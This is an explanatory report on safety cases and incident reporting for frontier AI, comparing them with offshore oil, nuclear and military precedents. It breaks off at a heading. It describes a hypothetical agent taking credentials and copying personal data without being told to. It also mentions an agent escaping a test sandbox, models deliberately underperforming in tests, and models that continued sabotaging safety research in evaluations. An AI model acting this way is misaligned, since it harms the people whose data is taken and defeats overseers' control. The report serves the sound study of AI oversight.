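# Safety cases and incident reporting for frontier AI: how the rules work and whether they can be copied abroad

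## What are safety cases and incident reports, and what does it mean to copy them?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An incident report is a notice to an authority that something has gone wrong with a system, or nearly has. Hazardous industries such as nuclear power relied on both long before anyone proposed them for artificial intelligence. In the 2020s, governments, researchers and AI companies began adapting them to the most capable general-purpose AI models. A country writing its rules now can borrow from places that have already written theirs.

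### Frontier models and their developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Examples from late 2026 are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and the companies that trained them are frontier developers. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers usually count the computing operations used in training. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which is further training that shapes how a model behaves. The law calls a frontier developer "large" if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Most of the law's duties apply only when the company exceeds the revenue threshold and its model exceeds the computing threshold, as the Carnegie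 Endowment (2025), a think tank, explained.

A model can probably be among the best in the world and still fall below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that training most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations, often far fewer. Some of those models had advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish's figure is for a single training run, whereas SB 53 also counts the operations used to modify an earlier model, so his disclosure doesn't settle which Claude models fall outside the law.

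Internal use is a developer's own use of a model, either before release or without ever releasing it. It matters for safety rules because a model can do damage from inside the company before it has any customers. Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, includes charts showing three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026. Companies can use such models for AI research, and Anthropic proposed tracking how much of that research AI itself performs in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

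### The argument before release

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, breaks a safety case into four parts: the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it isn't, so the developer has to show that the danger is small enough, rather than the regulator having to find it.

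A safety case must explain why what a company did makes the risk acceptable. A list of the tests it ran, or a certificate that it followed best practice, is not a safety case because it leaves out that explanation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes a British defence standard under which the case must also be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Typically the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to whoever decides on release, such as the company's board or a regulator.

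Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 people or more below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Experts first decide which capabilities would make serious harm possible. The developer then supplies test results, a report from outside red-teamers (people who try to make the system misbehave) and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to the model's abilities. The case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the model has used up that allowance, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one.

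A safety framework, which is easy to confuse with a safety case, is a company's standing policy for all its frontier models. It says which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A framework can require a safety case. According to AISI, Google DeepMind's called for one at one of its levels of protection. But a developer can't make a safety case just by showing that it followed its own framework. It also has to explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, which means defending the framework's thresholds.

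Safety cases have spread, but how well they work remains unsettled. Buhl and colleagues, who favour them, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of their effect in older industries, and that critics think they give false assurance. Practitioners mostly consider them effective. Safety cases for AI are harder still because the science is young. AISI wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full case covering the risks, such as loss of control, of models significantly more advanced than those of the day. Developers have since released much more advanced models.

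### The report afterwards

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused real-world harm or could have. One of its examples is an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. An event that could have caused harm but didn't is a near miss. It would be a near miss, for example, if an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) found a gap in the network around its test environment and got out, but a monitor cut it off before it reached anyone else's computer.

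The escape from the test environment is a near miss on Wei and Heim's definition, but it would probably qualify as a full incident under voluntary guidance from October 2026 by three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breaks the limits its operator set, whether or not it affects anyone outside. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The guidance uses "near-miss" for an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

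Definitions of an AI incident differ in other ways too. Wei and Heim exclude attacks in which outsiders compromise an AI system, but a workshop report that NIST, the US standards agency, announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes them, along with misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Each law also sets its own, usually much smaller, list of events that developers must report. Two countries can therefore both have "AI incident reporting" but collect reports of almost entirely different events.

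Incident reporting is distinct from information sharing and incident response. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, describes reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority, made after the event and within a set period. The information usually flows one way, from company to government. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of warnings among developers and researchers, and incident response is the work of containing the damage.

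Incident reports are useful even if every model has passed a safety review. Wei and Heim point out that abilities may appear unexpectedly after release, and that people use general-purpose models in so many settings that nobody can test them all. They also draw on normal accident theory, according to which severe failures in complex systems are inevitable over time.

### One model, followed through both

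A hypothetical developer wants to sell a model called Heron as an agent for long office tasks. The developer's framework lists computer intrusion as a dangerous capability. In its safety case, the developer claims that Heron can't break into another organisation's systems without a skilled person guiding it. As evidence, it cites trials in which Heron, given two hours at a time, never got past the first stage of an attack. An outside auditor accepts the argument, the board approves, and Heron goes on sale.

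Four months later, a customer asks Heron to reconcile some supplier accounts and leaves it running over a long weekend. The task stalls because a file is missing. Without being told to, Heron searches the customer's old logs, finds an administrator's password for a supplier's system, logs in and copies the file, along with several thousand personal records. The supplier notices on Tuesday.

Suppose the local law makes this event reportable, which not every law would. The developer files a report giving the date, a short, plain description of the event, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. California's reporting form must cover the same points. The report itself describes only a data theft, but a reviewer who reads it alongside the safety case can find the claim that failed. The trials were honest and their results still stand, but it was a mistake to assume that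 two hours was long enough to show what Heron could do. Every other claim that relied on two-hour trials is now in doubt too, even claims unrelated to computer intrusion.

The developer can repair the argument by narrowing its scope. It could limit how long Heron runs and block its access to stored passwords, then argue that the original claim holds within those limits. Or it could concede that Heron has the ability and argue that safeguards will catch attempts to use it. That requires new evidence, such as a capable red team trying and failing to get past the monitoring. Until a reviewer accepts one of these revisions, the safety case does not support the sale.

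If the password had expired and the login had failed, nobody would have been harmed, but the safety case would be in almost as much doubt, because Heron would still have looked for a way in and tried it. A country that collects reports only of actual harm would never learn about the failed attempt.

A lack of reports, however, is weak evidence that a safety case is right. If the underlying risk is steady and no catastrophe occurs in T years of operation, the usual statistical rule puts the yearly rate below about 3/T with 95% confidence. A thousand models running for a year without a catastrophe would still be compatible with a rate of 3 in 1,000, which is thirty thousand times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. Incident reports can disprove particular lower-level claims in a safety case, but they can't confirm the top-level claim on any timescale that matters.

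### What a country can copy

Political scientists call it policy transfer when one jurisdiction uses another's rules or institutions to design its own. A country can copy the wording of a rule on safety cases or incident reports, meaning its definitions, thresholds and deadlines. It can also copy the rule's purpose, which is what the drafters wanted it to achieve, and the institution that carries it out, with its office, staff and powers.

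California's definition of a frontier model has all three. The wording sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. The purpose, stated in the act, is to cover the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The institution is the state's Department of Technology, which must assess by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the definition still fits and recommend any changes. If a country copied only the number, the most efficient developers might already fall below its threshold, and no institution would be responsible for checking.

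Rules can share a purpose but differ in their details. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that many of them include incident reporting but set different deadlines, such as 72 hours in New York's RAISE bill and deadlines that depend on severity in California and the EU. A country can also copy the sentence "developers shall report" without having chosen whether it wants reports so that developers learn from each other's failures or so that it can punish the company at fault. Wei and Heim found that systems which do both are rare, because the two aims tend to require opposite designs: people who fear a fine won't volunteer a report.

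The institution that receives the reports is the hardest part to copy, and it is easy to leave out. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must set up a reporting channel, review what developers send and, from 2027, publish a yearly anonymised summary. Suppose another country copies the duty to report word for word but has the reports sent to a ministry with no AI staff. Heron's developer complies fully by filing on time, but nobody at the ministry has read the safety case, so nobody sees that the report undermines it, asks for the logs or warns the hospital that runs Heron overnight. The NIST workshop slides list as a pitfall the assumption that a reporting mandate can substitute for the capacity to respond.

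This is truer of some rules than others. A duty to publish a safety framework does some good even if no regulator reads it, because journalists, researchers and customers can, but a duty to file a confidential report does almost nothing unless someone competent reads it.

Three authorities besides the California office recur in this field. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that evaluates frontier models and studies how to write safety cases for them. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It tests models and signs voluntary agreements with developers. According to NIST's page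 for the centre, its remit also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is probably relevant to any country considering regulating American developers.

CAISSI also shows that an institution can exist and still have little capacity. In November 2026 it had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared this would politicise the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring more prominence and perhaps more money.

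## How did safety cases work in oil, nuclear and defence, and what happened when other countries copied them?

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The industry needed them because an accident could spread fallout over a large area. The offshore oil industry adopted them a generation later, after the fire on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha. Australia copied the offshore version, and the United States nearly did.

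### From Piper Alpha to the 1992 regulations

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded. The fire then burst the pipelines connecting the platform to its neighbours, and the gas in them fed the flames. The disaster killed 167 people.

Department of Energy inspectors had visited the platform only weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, called their inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" (quoted in Steinzor 2011, *Lessons from the North Sea*). The department also had a conflict of interest, since it was responsible for developing the oil industry as well as policing it.

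Britain had already tried two other approaches, according to *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011). In 1964 it extended its 1930s licensing rules for onshore wells to offshore wells, almost word for word. The rules required companies to follow the minister's safety instructions, and the minister told them to follow an industry code that had no legal force. The next year a BP rig called Sea Gem sank and 13 people died. The inquiry pointed to American practice and recommended detailed statutory rules. Parliament passed the necessary act in 1971, but officials took until 1980 to finish the regulations. They left well control until last, when some of the largest platforms were already producing oil.

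Cullen's report came out in November 1990 with 106 recommendations. Bud's Offshore Energy, an industry blog, quotes his objection to regulations that "impose solutions rather than objectives". He borrowed the safety case from the nuclear industry, according to Ships and Oil's *SEMS and the Safety Case*. The government accepted every recommendation and moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace regulator. HSE consulted on draft rules in February 1992, according to the head of its offshore division (Barrell, 1992), and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed that year. They required every installation, fixed or mobile, to have a safety case accepted by HSE.

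### How the regime works

An operator starts by identifying everything that could cause a major accident on its installation. For each hazard, it names the controls it relies on and explains how it will check that they still work. It must also describe how shifts hand over, how it trains key staff and supervises contractors, and what the crew should do in an emergency. A consultant cited by Steinzor estimated that the safety case for a medium-sized North Sea platform ran to between 390 and 610 pages.

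The operator must then argue that it has reduced the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case brought by the widow of a miner who died when a wall collapsed. The judge weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An owner may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so a precaution is still compulsory when its burden somewhat outweighs its benefit.

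HSE's guidance attached numbers to this. A worker's risk of death should be no higher than 1 in 1,000 per year, and below that ceiling the duty to keep reducing it continues. In cost-benefit terms, an operator must take a precaution if

C ≤ k × V × N

where C is its cost, N is the number of deaths it would be expected to prevent, V is the value placed on preventing one death, and k is a multiplier representing gross disproportion. Steinzor cites guidance with V at £1 million and k at 6. Suppose a blast wall would cut the yearly chance of an explosion that kills 50 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, and the platform has 20 years left. The wall would prevent 0.8 deaths on average (50 × 0.0008 × 20). Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending £800,000 on it, but ALARP requires the operator to build it at any price up to £4.8 million.

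HSE has since moved away from such calculations. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins writes in *Explaining “Safety Case”* (2012) that operators now mostly show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) by following good industry practice. A company that falls short of good practice will struggle to defend itself in court, and even one that meets it can lose if a safer method was practicable.

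Next, HSE accepts or rejects the case. The most detailed account of how its inspectors decide is *Response to Board questions regarding the effectiveness of safety case* (2014), which covers onshore refineries and chemical plants, where the regime is similar. Staff of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but can't regulate, wrote it after visiting Britain in March 2014. Specialists in each discipline assess the company's controls, then meet to decide whether the document has "serious deficiencies". If it does, HSE can order improvements. One lead inspector told the visitors that he rejected almost every first submission and that the negotiation afterwards was more valuable than the document.

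HSE seems to have been more lenient with the first offshore cases. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, HSE accepted many cases on the promise of later work because operators didn't have time to make all the necessary improvements before the 30 November 1995 deadline.

After a case is accepted, inspectors visit to check that the controls it describes exist and work. CSB staff heard that onshore inspectors spent about 70% of their time on inspections and carried out 10 to 15 a year at each refinery. HSE also shut down three or four onshore sites a year for serious deficiencies. Industry representatives told CSB staff that HSE's offshore inspectors were less rigorous. Offshore operators must also keep their cases up to date. In 2005 HSE lengthened the interval between full reviews from three years to five.

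### What the regime depends on

When Hopkins explained safety cases to American audiences, he found that British and Australian accounts took some essential features for granted. He argues that a safety case regime needs all five of the following: a systematic framework for managing hazards, a requirement to make the case to a regulator, workforce involvement, a competent and independent regulator, and a general duty of care. People usually picture the first two, and a country copying the rules could more easily miss the last three.

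Workers know how the equipment is really used, so employers must involve them in writing the safety case, and inspectors must consult their elected representatives. Unions often complain that this doesn't happen properly. One person at an offshore safety event told CSB staff that a deficient case probably meant the workforce hadn't been involved.

The regulator needs people who can argue with a company's risk managers as equals, which means paying them far more than regulators usually pay. Hopkins writes that many jurisdictions have made the "serious error" of thinking that legislation was enough.

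The general duty of care is the legal obligation to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, whether or not a specific rule applies. Hopkins illustrates its importance with a dispute over BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, proposed $87 million in further fines, partly because old relief valves didn't meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a "recommended practice" and that most American refineries didn't meet it either. Under a general duty, BP and OSHA would have argued about whether better valves were reasonably practicable.

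A safety case regime still has specific rules. An operator has to state which technical standards it will follow, and the regulator can then enforce them. The government can also prescribe some things directly, and Hopkins's example is the list of incidents that operators must report.

### Nimrod and "paper safety"

Britain's armed forces wrote safety cases for their aircraft without submitting them to an outside regulator. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a compartment with no fire suppression system. The design flaw was decades old, and BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had completed a safety case for the aircraft less than two years before the crash.

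The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, and writing its safety case had become a box-ticking exercise. Few people at the aircraft's home base knew the case existed.

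Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, told nuclear engineers in a speech that military safety cases had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety (Haddon-Cave 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote enormous documents, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked that people had followed the process and seldom asked whether the argument was any good. Cullen had heard much the same about railway safety cases when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999.

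The format may encourage this. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised the problem of confirmation bias in a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014). Unlike someone following a set procedure, someone who has to argue that a system is safe chooses which evidence to present, and may leave out evidence that it isn't. It's a good objection, and part of the answer is a reviewer whose job is to look for the missing evidence, but the Nimrod safety case had no such reviewer.

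Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep them. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would stop assuming the system was safe. He also recommended that the regulator and the armed forces write them, with a major role for front-line crews. He wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

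The ministry set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), in April 2010. It adopted Haddon-Cave's principles but refused the new name, on the grounds that people already understood the old one. In about 2012, the MAA External Audit Panel reported in *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* that the new regulations on safety cases were in place and crews were increasingly involved. But the MAA had never been fully staffed, and the panel hadn't examined in detail whether safety cases had become shorter.

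### Australia, the Gulf of Mexico and California

Australia copied the offshore regime in the 1990s but at first left the states and the Northern Territory to administer it. A government-commissioned review around 2000 found this arrangement too complicated to ensure effective regulation, and a single national safety regulator, NOPSA, opened in 2005. It wasn't responsible for the integrity of wells. In August 2009 a well blew out at the Montara field in the Timor Sea and leaked oil for about ten weeks. The Northern Territory's resources department had approved the drilling plans, and the official inquiry criticised it for taking a "minimalist" approach to its duties. The national regulator then took over wells, and in 2012 its successor, NOPSEMA, took on environmental management too. This put one competent body in charge of the whole regime, more than a decade after Australia had adopted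 it on paper.

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A US presidential commission recommended an approach similar to the North Sea safety case. Some oil executives who had worked under the British system praised it. John Crum of Apache told the Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010), that an operator has no excuse when things go wrong because "you're the one who wrote the plan".

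The US offshore regulator chose something weaker than a safety case, requiring each operator to have a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS) based on an existing industry standard. According to *The Role of the Regulator* (Weaver, 2014), SEMS was intended to imitate many of the principles of a safety case. An operator has to analyse its hazards and plan for them, but it doesn't have to persuade the regulator that the plan is good enough before work starts. Hopkins judged that the United States had the hazard framework and the beginnings of workforce involvement, but lacked the other three features.

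The regulator's director, James Watson, said that his agency would do "very few audits", because companies that relied on the government would stop managing safety themselves. A British committee under Lord Robens had made a similar complaint in 1972, that detailed rules made safety look like the government's job. Britain responded by making companies responsible for safety and having an expert regulator challenge them. The American rule also made companies responsible, but mostly without a regulator to challenge them.

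Hopkins blames the political system for some of this. Parts of a safety case regime would probably need legislation, which a divided Congress was unlikely to pass. The White House budget office also expects agencies to show in numbers that a new rule's benefits exceed its costs, which is very hard to do for accidents that happen decades apart. He devoted a separate paper to this obstacle, *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation* (Hopkins, 2013).

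In August 2012 a pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and the fire sent thousands of local residents to seek medical care. CSB staff then drafted a report recommending safety cases for the state's refineries. In January 2014 the agency's board asked for an expert panel to examine whether the approach worked, including what the accident data showed. Staff replied that a comparable panel after Texas City had cost about $30 million, paid by BP, and that they couldn't afford one. They visited Britain instead and came back with a very positive view of the onshore regime. Their account of how inspectors work is valuable, but they had already drafted the recommendation, so it doesn't replace the independent review the board wanted.

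In 2017 California tightened its refinery rules but did not adopt safety cases, so a refinery can still operate without the regulator having accepted one. Refiners now have to analyse hazards more thoroughly, and workers can stop unsafe work, a power CSB staff had also recommended.

### Steinzor's case against importing them

Steinzor argues that the British system was the wrong choice for America. She would rather require the best available fail-safe technology, publish companies' compliance documents and impose heavy civil and criminal liability. Her objections concern secrecy, the level of risk allowed, and staffing.

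British offshore safety cases were confidential, whereas American pollution permits are public. She doubts that outsiders can hold a company to a plan they can't read. This is a fair criticism of British practice, but a safety case doesn't have to be secret. CSB staff found that Australia publishes summaries, and that Britain did too until it stopped for security reasons after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

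She compares Britain's limit, a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, with the US Supreme Court's suggestion that a 1 in 1,000 risk could be significant enough to regulate. The British limit is arguably worse than she makes it sound, because over a 30-year career it adds up to a 3% chance of being killed at work. But it is a ceiling, and operators must go below it wherever that is reasonably practicable. She also objects that Britain values a life at £1 million, then about $1.58 million, when the US Environmental Protection Agency used $8.8 million. But she reports elsewhere in the article that the guidance multiplies the British figure by six, which would require spending up to about $9.5 million per life saved, more than the American figure.

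Her strongest argument is about staffing. In late 2010 the American regulator had 55 inspectors for about 3,500 offshore facilities, or one for every 63, and she predicted that Congress wouldn't pay for many more. Reviewing thousands of safety cases, each several hundred pages long, would have overwhelmed the agency. If it had accepted them anyway, it would have repeated Nimrod's paper safety on a larger scale.

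She also asks why BP, which had long experience of the North Sea system, failed so badly in the Gulf. BP's failure is good evidence against the claim that writing safety cases changes a company's culture everywhere it operates. It is weaker evidence on whether safety cases restrain a company where a regulator enforces them, because BP's rig in the Gulf was under American rules.

Paterson views the British record more favourably. He accepts that it has weaknesses but thinks the approach is basically sound and should be improved. He too sees good reasons not to copy the whole regime elsewhere, so the two are closer on that practical question than they first appear.

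### Did safety cases reduce accidents?

Supporters point out that Britain's part of the North Sea had no major catastrophe in the two decades after Piper Alpha. But it had only two, Sea Gem and Piper Alpha, in the 24 years or so before the reforms. At that rate, there would still have been about a one in six chance of none in the next 22 years.

Comparisons between countries are also inconclusive. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission, said that the fatality rate in the Gulf was five times the North Sea's, according to Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US*. Steinzor answers with figures that drilling contractors reported to their trade association. Added up over 2007 to 2009, they come to:

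| | US waters | European waters |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 112.9 million | 106.0 million |
| Deaths | 5 | 1 |
| Injuries causing lost work time | 108 | 171 |
| All recordable incidents | 651 | 505 |

Europe did better on deaths and recordable incidents, but worse on injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. With only six deaths, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Contractors submitted the figures voluntarily, nobody audited them, and "European waters" covers more than Britain. The number of workers who slip on deck is also a poor guide to the chance of an explosion, as Steinzor herself says.

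HSE's record of offshore oil and gas leaks, which holds over 4,000 reports, is the closest thing to a measure of explosion risk. CSB staff cite it as showing a long decline. In more recent industry data, leaks fell by roughly half in three years and then started to rise again. But HSE's record begins in 1992, the year of the regulations, so it can't show whether leaks were already falling before then.

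Even a proper before-and-after comparison could not easily isolate the effect of safety cases, because so much else changed. Britain replaced its regulator and, by March 1996, had made four sets of new offshore safety regulations, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard (1996)). Operators also installed 57 subsea isolation systems, which can cut off the flow of gas from a pipeline to a burning platform. Only ten had existed before Piper Alpha, and the new ones cost more than £250 million, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*. Operators used safety assessments to decide where to put them, so some of any safety improvement may be due to the kind of analysis a safety case involves, though not necessarily to the legal requirement to submit one.

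The most serious attempt at an evaluation that Hopkins could find was a 2006 study of the onshore regime, commissioned by HSE. It found no direct evidence that the regime had reduced the risk of major accidents, but the researchers wouldn't have expected any because such accidents are so rare. Hopkins relies instead on expert opinion, which is mostly favourable but comes largely from people who work within the system. Leveson has claimed that some industries using safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, a former British safety case regulator, replied that she hadn't substantiated this claim and that the published North Sea data didn't support it.

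HSE's audit of 100 offshore installations, published in 2007, is probably more informative than the accident counts, because inspectors looked directly at equipment that safety cases are supposed to keep in working order. They rated the general condition of the plant as poor on more than half of the installations. The ventilation systems meant to seal the crew's refuge against smoke and gas failed to some degree in 64% of tests. Companies had cut staff and maintenance when oil prices were low in the 1990s, and were using theoretical risk assessments to compensate for worn-out equipment. These installations were all supposed to have an accepted safety case, and the problems came to light because HSE sent people to test the equipment.

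## What would a safety case for a frontier AI model have to show?

A safety case for an AI model makes an argument with the same parts as an oil company's, but it has to rely much more on tests. The oil company can describe its blast walls, valves and fire pumps, and engineers know fairly well how those behave, while an AI developer mostly has records of what its model did in tests.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

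The four parts of a safety case form a hierarchy. The top claim is that the system meets its objectives within a stated scope, which specifies the system, its tools, who uses it and for how long. Narrower claims sit below the top claim and should together establish it. The evidence sits below those claims, and arguments connect the levels. Engineers often draw the hierarchy as a diagram, using a notation such as Claims Arguments Evidence or Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Feakins and colleagues report that about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN by 2014.

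In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt part of the argument. It may show that a claim is false, or only that the evidence doesn't support it. A safety case should list the known defeaters and answer them. Any that can't be answered are residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept that risk.

### A small safety case for one risk

Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical office agent, also has to show that Heron won't help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer's top claim is that for the next 12 months Heron, as sold on the company's website, won't meaningfully help someone without biological training make a weapon that could kill 1,000 people. The developer supports this with four narrower claims.

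| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| An untrained person would get stuck at certain known stages | Interviews with specialists; studies of past attempts | A stage or a route that the specialists overlooked |
| Heron gives no more help at those stages than a search engine does | A trial in which novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks, half of them with Heron | Stand-in tasks that differ from the real ones in some way that matters; too few novices |
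| The trial drew out the best that Heron can do | Testers switched off its refusals, gave it extra tools and trained it further | Signs that Heron underperformed on purpose; a better way of prompting it |
| Nothing will change this within 12 months | A forecast of gains from better tools; a security audit | A major update to Heron; theft of the model |

The trial with novices could be reported accurately and still establish very little. Suppose 40 novices use Heron and 40 use a search engine, and three in the first group finish the task, compared with two in the second. The developer can fairly report no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.26 to 8.5, so Heron might make a novice eight times as likely to succeed.

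The top claim could also be false even if all four narrower claims were true. Heron might add nothing at any single stage but still be very good at planning and managing the whole project. Better test results wouldn't fix this defect in the argument. The top claim doesn't cover people with biological training, who might get more out of Heron than a novice would, so the developer would need a separate argument about them.

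### Arguing that a model can't, or that it won't

*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the usual list of arguments. It covers catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Heron's developer is using what the paper calls an inability argument, the kind in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. Such an argument doesn't depend on any theory of the model's goals. Its weakness is that developers are trying to make their models more capable, and an ability that makes a model a better laboratory assistant may also make it more dangerous.

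Once a model has the ability, the developer can argue that it is trustworthy, meaning that it will behave as intended even though it could do harm. For biological weapons, Heron would have to refuse everyone who asked for help, however cleverly they disguised the request. For sabotage, it would have to have no hidden aims, or at least never act on them. Trustworthiness is much harder to show than a lack of ability, because the developer needs evidence of how the model would behave in situations that nobody has tested.

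One source of such evidence is the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but it may be getting less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

A developer can also argue that safeguards outside the model, such as monitors and limits on access, would prevent the harm whatever the model tried to do.

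### From a proposal to templates

In the same year as Clymer, Buhl and colleagues suggested that a regulator could use such arguments to check whether a company had met its legal duties. They thought the flexibility of safety cases made them suitable for AI. A regulator that prescribed particular tests would have to keep rewriting its rules as models advanced. A regulator that asks for a safety case can instead decide how much risk is acceptable and let the developer, which knows the system best, choose the methods.

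This flexibility means the regulator has to judge an argument it didn't design, and Buhl and colleagues list the shortage of people able to do so among the main obstacles. Their advice to governments is therefore fairly cautious. They recommend that governments support research, help outside reviewers get established and encourage developers to write and share safety cases. Governments should then, in their view, consider using safety cases to check compliance with any future regulation.

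AISI started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its researchers later published templates and sketches based on Clymer's categories. Developers can use one template to argue that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. The developer describes who might attack what, chooses test tasks that represent the difficult parts of those attacks, sets the test conditions and shows that the model's results fall short. AISI researchers also sketched a case based on safeguards outside the model. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

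### What 300 clean trials are worth

Heron's developer might give up on inability and argue that Heron can be trusted. Its testers ask for help with a weapon 300 times, disguising the request in various ways, and Heron refuses every time. If Heron's true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives the same 95% limit as for years without a catastrophe, with trials in place of years:

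p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 3/300 = 1%

A 1% failure rate would mean about 10,000 failures over a million similar requests. The true number could well be zero, but 300 trials can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and they probably aren't. Testers seldom invent 300 unrelated requests. They might write 30 and reword each one ten times. If Heron treats all ten versions of a request alike, the developer has in effect run 30 trials, and the upper limit rises to just under 10%, or about 95,000 failures in a million. In between, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

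n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the number of trials, m is the number of versions of each request and r is the correlation between their results. With r at 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55, and the limit is a little over 5%. Rewording the same 30 requests another thousand times would barely help.

The trials also have to be representative of real use or harder than it. Engineers often test equipment under worse conditions than they expect it to meet, which can make even a modest number of tests informative. An AI developer can easily run tests that are too easy and miss failures that harder ones would reveal. When AISI tested whether several models would sabotage safety research, none did so unprompted. It then put the models into situations where an act of sabotage was already under way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time,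 and Opus 4.7 never did.

### When the model suspects a test

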